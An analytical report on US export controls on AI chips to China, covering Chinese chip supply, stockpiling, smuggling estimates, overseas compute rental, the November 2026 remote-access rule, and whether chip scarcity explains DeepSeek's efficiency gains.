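The Institute for Progress's forecast now looks too low. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first six months of 2026, already more than the 310,000 chips that the lower estimate implies for the whole year. Epoch AI's more recent figure of just under 4 per cent covers only Huawei. A Chinese think tank cited by the state-run Global Times estimates that all Chinese suppliers together accounted for 6 per cent of world AI chip supply in the first half of 2026, and the United States for 94 per cent. About 4 to 6 per cent is therefore a better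 estimate of China's share than 1 to 2 per cent, though the lower range is still reasonable for chips with Chinese HBM.

IDC's and TrendForce's forecasts are harder to reconcile. Figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* put total shipments in China at about 4 million chips in 2025. Chinese firms had 41 per cent of that total, which matches IDC's figure for the year in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19 per cent in 2026, which would bring them to about 4.8 million. Nvidia had shipped 678,000 by June. Even if it shipped no more that year, it would have 14 per cent of the market, more than the roughly 10 per cent that TrendForce leaves for all foreign suppliers.

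The two firms must be counting different things. TrendForce covers only high-end chips, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it included or whether it counted smuggled ones. TrendForce's forecast has also changed a lot since December 2025, when it was about 50 per cent. The bank UBS does not expect domestic suppliers to approach 90 per cent until 2028. IDC's numbers are the safer guide because they describe chips already shipped.

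### What company accounts reveal about the controls' effect

Chinese firms gained some of their market share directly from the controls, picking up customers when Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips in China. But new customers do not immediately make SMIC or CXMT better at manufacturing.

A researcher might compare Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms to find out whether the controls raised capacity. But Washington tends to list firms that are advancing, so a listed firm that spends more on research might have done so anyway. Unlisted firms also react to the threat of being next, which makes them a poor comparison group. For example, more than 800 full-time staff at the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers worked on the company's early preparations, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

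*The True Impact* tracks research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chip tools. Spending had grown extremely fast since 2015, before the controls began, and it kept growing after them, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. This pattern does not fit the simple explanation that the controls set off a boom.

One interpretation in the study is that the 2018 to 2020 controls made Chinese fabs want local tools while Chinese toolmakers could still get American parts and advice, and that the 2022 and 2023 rules removed much of that help when demand for local tools was already near its peak. Another is that the fabs were busy stockpiling foreign machines. The accounts are not enough to settle this, since they include no comparison group and omit Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries.

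Sales figures since then fit better with the view that denial helped Chinese toolmakers. They supplied between 9.6 and 15 per cent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, about the same as before the controls tightened. CSIS analysts put the share at 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Part of that increase may come from fabs finishing their stockpiling, and the estimates may use different methods.

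The analysts also note that 35 per cent exceeds a Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent. China may not have met that target, though, because the government's 2015 roadmap applied it to equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes, and the recent gains are probably in older ones, such as SMIC's 28 nm.

Stockpiling also helped American toolmakers. From 2016 to 2024, revenue from China at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster every year than their revenue elsewhere. But in a separate CSIS study, American companies said that Chinese customers were designing out their equipment and that their sales had grown much less than they otherwise would have.

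Nvidia's losses are easier to see. China brought in $17 billion, or 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, in the fiscal year before Washington blocked the H20, and Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge because of the block, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Critics worry that such losses will shrink American research budgets. But Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled in the fiscal year before the block. The Institute for Progress points out that when memory and factory capacity are scarce, Nvidia can use them for chips it sells elsewhere.

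### Solar panels, electric cars and guaranteed customers

China has also come to lead industries in which the United States did not restrict its access to technology. *The True Impact* points to solar cells. Washington put no controls on the equipment used to make them, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, is a leading domestic supplier of equipment for both solar cells and chips. The Chinese government backed it in both fields, but chip tools are far more complex.

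A foreign company, Tesla, directly helped China's electric car industry. It began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. By November 2024, more than 95 per cent of the parts in its Shanghai factory were local, according to a state-run newspaper. The same supply chain now serves Tesla's competitors. Feith also lists high-speed rail, shipbuilding, drones and telecoms.

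These cases show that China can master a technology without being denied it. Denial may still have made a difference to chips, and *The True Impact* itself warns against drawing firm conclusions from these cases about what controls would have done. The cases do suggest that denial deprives China of help from foreign companies. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese chip engineers, kept their machines running and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes, much as Tesla helped its suppliers.

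But the export controls also gave Chinese chipmakers committed customers. AI developers who run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei can use what they learn to fix CANN and design better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is happening but is still at an early stage, because Chinese labs use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

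Even without the controls, Beijing might have ordered customers to buy from Chinese chipmakers. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to reserve demand for Huawei even if the United States sells freely, so American sales would do little to slow Chinese chipmakers. That prediction is reasonable now, but it is less convincing as an account of what would have happened without the controls, because Beijing backed away from a similar order to its banks in 2015.

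Because of the controls, Chinese firms will most likely supply most of their own market sooner but take longer to match the best foreign chips. CXMT has experienced both effects. Huawei needs CXMT's HBM because the controls restrict supplies from South Korea, but the Institute for Progress says that restrictions on chipmaking tools have also slowed China's HBM production. CXMT's revenue rose about sevenfold in a year, to 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. The Global Times presented this as a sign that American controls were speeding up self-sufficiency, while CXMT's president attributed it to greater capacity and higher memory prices during a shortage.

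## How did Chinese firms get foreign computing power despite the controls?

Chips sold under Chinese brands made up less than a third of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms around the end of 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese firms owned or rented. The firms rented the largest part of the rest in other countries, bought some while it was still legal, and smuggled some past the controls.

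### Buying before the rules changed

ChinaTalk estimates how many of Nvidia's chips Chinese firms bought before each new rule banned them:

| Nvidia chip | Period of legal sale | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

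AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e, for a total of roughly 463,000.

Chinese firms would have bought many of these chips anyway, so not all of this was stockpiling. In the one year of A800 and H800 sales, they acquired two and a half times as much computing power as in the two years of A100 sales. Fear of another rule probably explains some of the increase, but AI companies everywhere also began buying more chips after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

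Chinese firms also stocked up on foreign HBM and chipmaking tools. Huawei can use the HBM to make and sell more Ascend chips. Tools are useful for longer, because a lithography machine can keep producing chips for years if the fab can get parts and servicing. Advance warning of a rule on tools or memory therefore helps Chinese chipmakers, while advance warning of a rule on finished chips mostly helps Chinese AI developers, who can stock up on Nvidia chips instead of buying Chinese ones.

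Huawei also obtained processor dies. TSMC reportedly made about 2.9 million for it after the 2020 cut-off, on orders placed by front companies. TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024 and could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report cited in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip contains one die and its 910C contains two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC's dies would have been enough for all of them, with about a million left over, although SMIC also made some dies.

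Stockpiles delay the effects of a rule, because in the first year or two developers still have chips and Huawei still has memory.

### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Smuggling paid because the best legal chips were much weaker than the banned ones. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $80,000 for computing power equal to one H100. One broker reportedly charged $120 million for servers containing 2,400 real H100s, or $50,000 each. The H20 was still a reasonable purchase for running finished models, because it has plenty of fast memory, but developers who wanted to train a model had a strong reason to look elsewhere. The penalties were also a weak deterrent. CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than twice the US government's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

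Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. It used two methods, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips on sale inside it.

For the missing chips, they listed a dozen cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and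 some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80 per cent of the reported volume was real, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has a much larger effect. If investigators have found 80 per cent of the smuggling, the true total is only a quarter larger than the known one, but if they have found 10 per cent, it is ten times as large. Epoch AI chose a middle value of 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Multiplying the middle values gives about 900,000 H100e, but Epoch AI also allowed for the chance that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and its median for this method is 530,000.

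The researchers estimated smuggling from the chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists' reports suggested that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The researchers assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and buyers arrange the rest themselves, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

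The two medians are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both calculations use some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also took much of its dealer calculation from earlier work by CNAS, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Another earlier estimate, from ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure and added its own estimate for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e.

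Epoch AI counts 23 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk (466,000 against 378,000) but 47 per cent more computing power. The gap in computing power is wider because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A single court case can also change the estimates. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

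Given the known cases, the total is unlikely to be far below 290,000 unless the Supermicro or Megaspeed allegations are largely wrong. The upper end is much less certain because it depends on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected.

Tighter controls can increase smuggling. When Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers lost their best legal option, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips by July. Washington then allowed H20 sales again, but Beijing restricted imports, so Chinese policy may have sustained some of the demand for smuggled chips.

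### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese firm can use Nvidia chips without owning them by paying a data centre in another country for computing time and using the chips over the internet. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

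Chinese firms contracted for foreign computing power, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, while Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Such contracts were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, even for data centres inside the United States.

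ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had access to about 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the least certain number in the count because cloud companies do not disclose their customers, and Zakaria had to add an allowance for undiscovered contracts.

He also doubts that Chinese firms can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over such a distance causes delays. He is probably wrong, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the distance to the engineers in China makes little difference. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a more serious obstacle.

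### A balance sheet for China's compute

ChinaTalk's four categories add up to about 2.8 million H100e, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total is roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 20 million. The right-hand column below uses Epoch AI's median for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's.

| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk's count (H100e) | With Epoch AI's smuggling estimate (H100e) |
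|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 463,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| Chinese brands | 904,000 | 904,000 |
| **Total inside China** | **1,819,000** | **2,027,000** |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 1,026,000 |
| **Total** | **2,845,000** | **3,053,000** |
| Smuggled share inside China | 25% | 33% |
| Smuggled share of total | 16% | 22% |

Epoch AI says smuggled chips would be about a third of China's computing power, but that leaves out chips rented abroad. If those are included, the same smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, come to just over a fifth. The share depends more on how many chips were smuggled than on whether rented chips are counted. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, most of the computing power inside China would be smuggled, and at the bottom less than a fifth would be.

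Rented chips make up 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the share was roughly 30 per cent. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to have access to about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2026. Adding Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100e, to ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China would make rented chips about 27 per cent of the total. Including other Chinese chipmakers' output would bring the share closer to a quarter. The estimates differ less on how much computing power Chinese firms rent than on how much China has at home.

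The figure for Chinese brands may also overstate China's own production. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e, and most of its chips may contain dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. If all of Huawei's chips were counted as foreign for that reason, the remaining Chinese brands would supply only about 7 per cent of the total for all brands.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, also reaches 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. He calculates that answering users' requests would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so this work requires 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training brings the number to about 558,000. He assumes that only a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment, so he multiplies by five to get the total.

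That last step multiplies the estimate by five, and it seems to correct for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or for the next training run. On average, only about 270,000 H100e would be running, and dividing that by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million. The result also depends heavily on the percentage chosen. Dividing the 558,000 by Corvino's own range of 10 to 30 per cent gives anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million. His match with Zakaria's count is therefore poor evidence that the count is right.

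### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government introduced a rule on 16 November 2026 to limit Chinese firms' rental of computing power abroad. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same limit applies to companies based in other countries under a US arms embargo.

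A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, Tencent's Japanese contract is about 50 times the limit. But 750 chips are still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which 750 chips of the same kind could do in about five months.

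The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, which prevents a customer from spreading one large job over linked sites to stay below the limit at each. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes linked centres as those that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. The rule also covers computing power that an intermediary rents on a Chinese company's behalf. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), this includes using the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

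Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A data centre that imported its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it rents more than the limit to Chinese firms (National Law Review, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to five countries that Washington considers likely transit points for smugglers.

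It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority to do all this. US export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller sends none of these to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to remote access. The bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS now claims much of this power without the bill.

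BIS avoids the problem by regulating the hardware. It can refuse to let a chip leave the United States for a particular use, and it treats a later change of use as a new transfer of the chip, which needs its own licence. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments. Even before the rule, Tan wrote that BIS could attach conditions to exports for foreign data centres. The argument is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

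BIS also maintains that the October 2023 rule already barred some of these rentals, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia seems to have taken that possibility seriously, since it had required data centres to do 51 per cent of their business with non-Chinese companies (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). But in May 2025 BIS had warned only that training AI models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A company reading that warning could reasonably have concluded that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed.

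Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry objected to American authority over data centres in other countries, calling the rule "long-arm jurisdiction".

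The controls also appear not to cover chips in American data centres, because the main licence requirement applies to chips going to foreign countries, and a sale to an American company operating in the United States is not an export. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

### What the leaks do to the pressure to indigenize

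Smuggled and rented chips made up about half of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count, so they greatly reduced the harm that the controls did to Chinese AI developers. They also gave developers less reason to use Chinese chips. CNAS found that just two of 22 notable models with known hardware, all developed only in China by 2025, had been trained on Chinese chips. The record since 2022 therefore shows the effects of controls that were partly evaded. Stricter controls would probably have hurt developers more and given them more reason to use Huawei's chips.

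Tencent's reaction to the November rule supports this, since it considered moving much of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. But Chinese factories cannot quickly meet the extra demand, so in the short run more pressure to buy Chinese chips may lengthen queues rather than increase supply. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times says that SMIC is already running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. He expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

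Rented computing power is also easier to take away than chips already in China. Firms had warning of the rule because The Information reported it before its release, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. On 12 November, Reuters described them as scrambling for capacity abroad, but a contract signed in that rush could still need a licence within 90 days. Tan saw this as a reason to wait, because Washington could cut off rentals quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but could use the threat only once. The risk of losing access also gives Chinese firms a reason to treat foreign data centres as temporary and prepare a domestic alternative.

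Closing the leaks in the export controls would not alone determine how hard Chinese firms try to replace foreign chips with domestic ones, because Beijing also controls some of the supply. Reuters reported on 5 November that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so this was nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

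## Did the chip shortage cause DeepSeek's efficiency gains?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. V3 scored about as well as leading American models on many tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million. Critics of the export controls concluded that a shortage of good chips had led Chinese engineers to find ways to manage with fewer. DeepSeek has published enough about its methods to check that claim one technique at a time.

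### How V3 saves computing power, memory and communication

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter, or adjustable number, is used to process every token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a sparse design, known as a mixture of experts. In most layers, a router picks eight of 256 small networks, called experts, for each token, and one more expert handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts the computation needed for training at about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

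Routers in sparse models tend to overuse a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead adjust each expert's score after every training step, raising it if the expert was underused and lowering it if it was overused.

Compressed attention saves memory. While generating text, a model keeps a record of all earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process them again. V3 stores a much shorter list of numbers for each token and rebuilds the full record from it when needed. Its cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, and an H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

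DeepSeek also did most of V3's training calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and in theory doubles the speed of calculation, but it causes rounding errors. When many numbers share one scale, a single unusually large number makes the rest less precise, so the engineers gave each small group its own scale. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. They fixed this by regularly moving the partial sums to another part of the chip that adds more precisely. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of the 16-bit version.

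The last group of changes deals with communication. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's slowed-down version of the H100 for China. Eight chips share a server and exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, which runs at 400 gigabytes per second on an H800 instead of the H100's 900. Servers exchange data over a separate network, InfiniBand. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to move between chips. Communication took about as long as computation, which would have left the chips idle roughly half the time without a remedy.

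The engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips work on one batch of data while sending another. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data. They avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a layer's calculations between chips, because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink.

### What the $5.576 million covers

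DeepSeek calculated its cost figure by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

The main training would have taken about 54 days on all 2,048 chips. The figures are plausible for a sparse model of this size, but they cover only the final run. DeepSeek states that they exclude earlier research and test runs. They also exclude salaries, chip purchases, and the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

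Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published soon after R1, cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. The $6 million cost of the V3 training run would be about half a per cent of that. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and supports the controls. He also writes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not the billions that some commentators had compared with DeepSeek's figure.

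### The argument that scarcity led to innovation

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a Brookings commentary from January 2025, argued that if DeepSeek's cost figures were accurate, the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI. An American company with plenty of chips can improve a model by using more of them, so it has less reason to use each one well. DeepSeek did not have that option, so it looked for efficiency instead. The commentary added that China would be in a powerful position once it had both these methods and advanced chips of its own.

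Accounts from inside DeepSeek support part of this. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's limits. They had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said the company studied new model structures to get more capability from limited resources.

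Liang was blunter in a leaked transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors, though he has not confirmed that it is authentic. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated parts of it. Asked where Chinese models might beat American ones, he named cost, and said of the Americans that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". He was trying to raise money at the time, and low costs were part of his pitch.

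### DeepSeek was economising before the controls

High-Flyer's engineers were already getting more out of cheaper hardware in 2021, when Chinese firms could still buy Nvidia's best chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s from that period. The engineers chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into standard server slots, and gave each server one network card instead of the nine in Nvidia's design. Each server delivered about 83 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's for 60 per cent of the price, and the whole cluster cost about half as much. To make up for the slower connections, they wrote software that overlapped communication with computation, as DualPipe later did for V3.

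The engineers were saving money, which every company has reason to do. When the controls later created a similar problem that money could not solve, they already had the skills to deal with it. The old cluster also shows that DeepSeek was not short of chips for a start-up. At the conversion rate in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute, 10,000 A100s equal about 3,100 H100s, more than the 2,048 H800s that trained V3.

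Other Chinese laboratories also weaken the scarcity argument. If a shortage of chips were enough to make developers efficient, these laboratories, which worked under the same controls, should have been ahead by July 2024, almost two years after the October 2022 rules. Liang estimated that month that the best Chinese work needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign work for the same result. Weaker model design and training doubled the requirement, and learning less from the data doubled it again. Most of the laboratories had copied the structure of Meta's Llama models, which he considered two generations behind the frontier in efficiency.

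DeepSeek differed from them mainly in how it organised research, which the export controls don't explain. Compressed attention began with a young researcher who had studied how attention methods evolved and wanted to design an alternative. DeepSeek built a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. It let staff use its chips without approval and had no outside investors pressing for products.

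### Efficiency also rises where chips are plentiful

American companies have also steadily cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Amodei guesses that it falls about fourfold a year. He also judges V3 to be weaker than the leading American models, which were about a year older, by an amount equivalent to halving their computing power. On that basis, a model like V3 should cost 4 × 2 = 8 times less to train than they did. V3's $5.6 million would then be in line with an American model that cost $45 million. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, slightly behind the trend.

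This calculation depends on Amodei's guess. He also cites a rate of 1.68 times a year, which his former team at OpenAI published in 2020 but which he thinks is out of date. At that rate, the expected saving is only 3.4 times, and V3 saved much more. His argument does show that AI can get cheaper without a chip shortage, but not that DeepSeek would have progressed as quickly without one.

Amodei also denies that DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals. He thinks its reported 50,000 Hopper chips would be within a factor of two or three of what the American companies had. But that total mixes H100s, H800s and H20s, and an H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's computing power. If half the chips were H20s, the total would equal about 29,000 H100s. According to Brookings, the suggestion that DeepSeek had more computing power than it disclosed was unsubstantiated.

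In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This confirms that chips were scarce for DeepSeek, as Brookings assumes, but undermines the conclusion that scarcity sped the company up. With more chips, DeepSeek could have trained larger models and run more of the experiments that lead to new methods.

The export controls probably made efficiency a higher priority at DeepSeek and influenced some of its engineering, but they do little to explain why the company was good at building efficient models.

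### Did V3 learn from American models?

Some of V3's ability may have come from distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can pick up skills that took the other developer a great deal of research to create. *Flying high*, an article on DeepSeek's rise, reports that OpenAI has said it has evidence that points to DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, against OpenAI's terms of service.

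Companies also routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes distilling reasoning skills from one of its own R1 models. For the later V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one general model.

If OpenAI's accusation of distillation is true, the comparison of costs is weaker evidence that DeepSeek reached V3's level of ability cheaply on its own, because OpenAI paid for part of the research behind it. But distillation would not explain the savings in computing power and memory, which come from DeepSeek's engineering. V3 needs 250 billion calculations per token because of its structure, wherever its training data came from.

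### Which techniques would an unrestricted laboratory want?

Most of DeepSeek's efficiency gains would have been worth pursuing without a chip shortage, because sparse experts, compressed attention and 8-bit training cut costs on any hardware. The shift to sparse models began with GPT-4, according to An and colleagues, and Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time before DeepSeek used it at this scale. American laboratories are also short of memory. Zhao and colleagues point out that models' memory needs have been growing by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory typically grows by less than 50 per cent.

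The communication methods look more like products of the controls, but only some of them depend on the slower NVLink. Limiting each token to four servers, for example, does not. The limit reduces traffic on InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed, by having NVLink distribute the data inside each server. This would help even more on an H100, where full-speed NVLink is about nine times as fast as one InfiniBand connection, compared with about four times on an H800. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4.

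The export controls therefore best explain the decision to train without tensor parallelism and some of the low-level code tuned to the H800. A lab with H100s could still have used DualPipe, but would have needed it less.

Most of DeepSeek's methods are also useful to laboratories with plenty of chips, so they could have been invented at one, and several build on work from such laboratories. The controls may still have played a part, because a shortage can push engineers to find techniques that everyone wants.

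### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The biggest savings are in handling very long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of compressed attention. In one, the model merges the records of neighbouring tokens and then reads only the most relevant merged records. In the other, it merges far more tokens into each record but reads all the records. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the calculations per new token that its predecessor V3.2 did, and its cache of these records is 10 per cent of the size. Any developer would want these savings, but they are especially valuable in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

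V4's engineers also found a faster way to run sparse models. They divide the experts into small groups, so that a chip can compute with one group while data for the next is still arriving. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, they measured speeds 1.5 to 1.73 times higher in general use. They released the code for Nvidia's chips.

According to TrendForce, Huawei's Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, could run V4 on the day it came out, whereas previously only Nvidia's chips had been ready on the first day and others took months. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's programs for running models did not work well with V4. But Ascend users still depend on a separate version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, reports that this version rewrites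 large parts of the original and has only some of the features that Nvidia users get.

Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 differ. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. Huawei's more modest claim is easier to believe because the company had every reason to advertise a larger role. The South China Morning Post reported that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Developers have since done more on Huawei's hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes further training of all the parameters in V4 models on an Ascend cluster.

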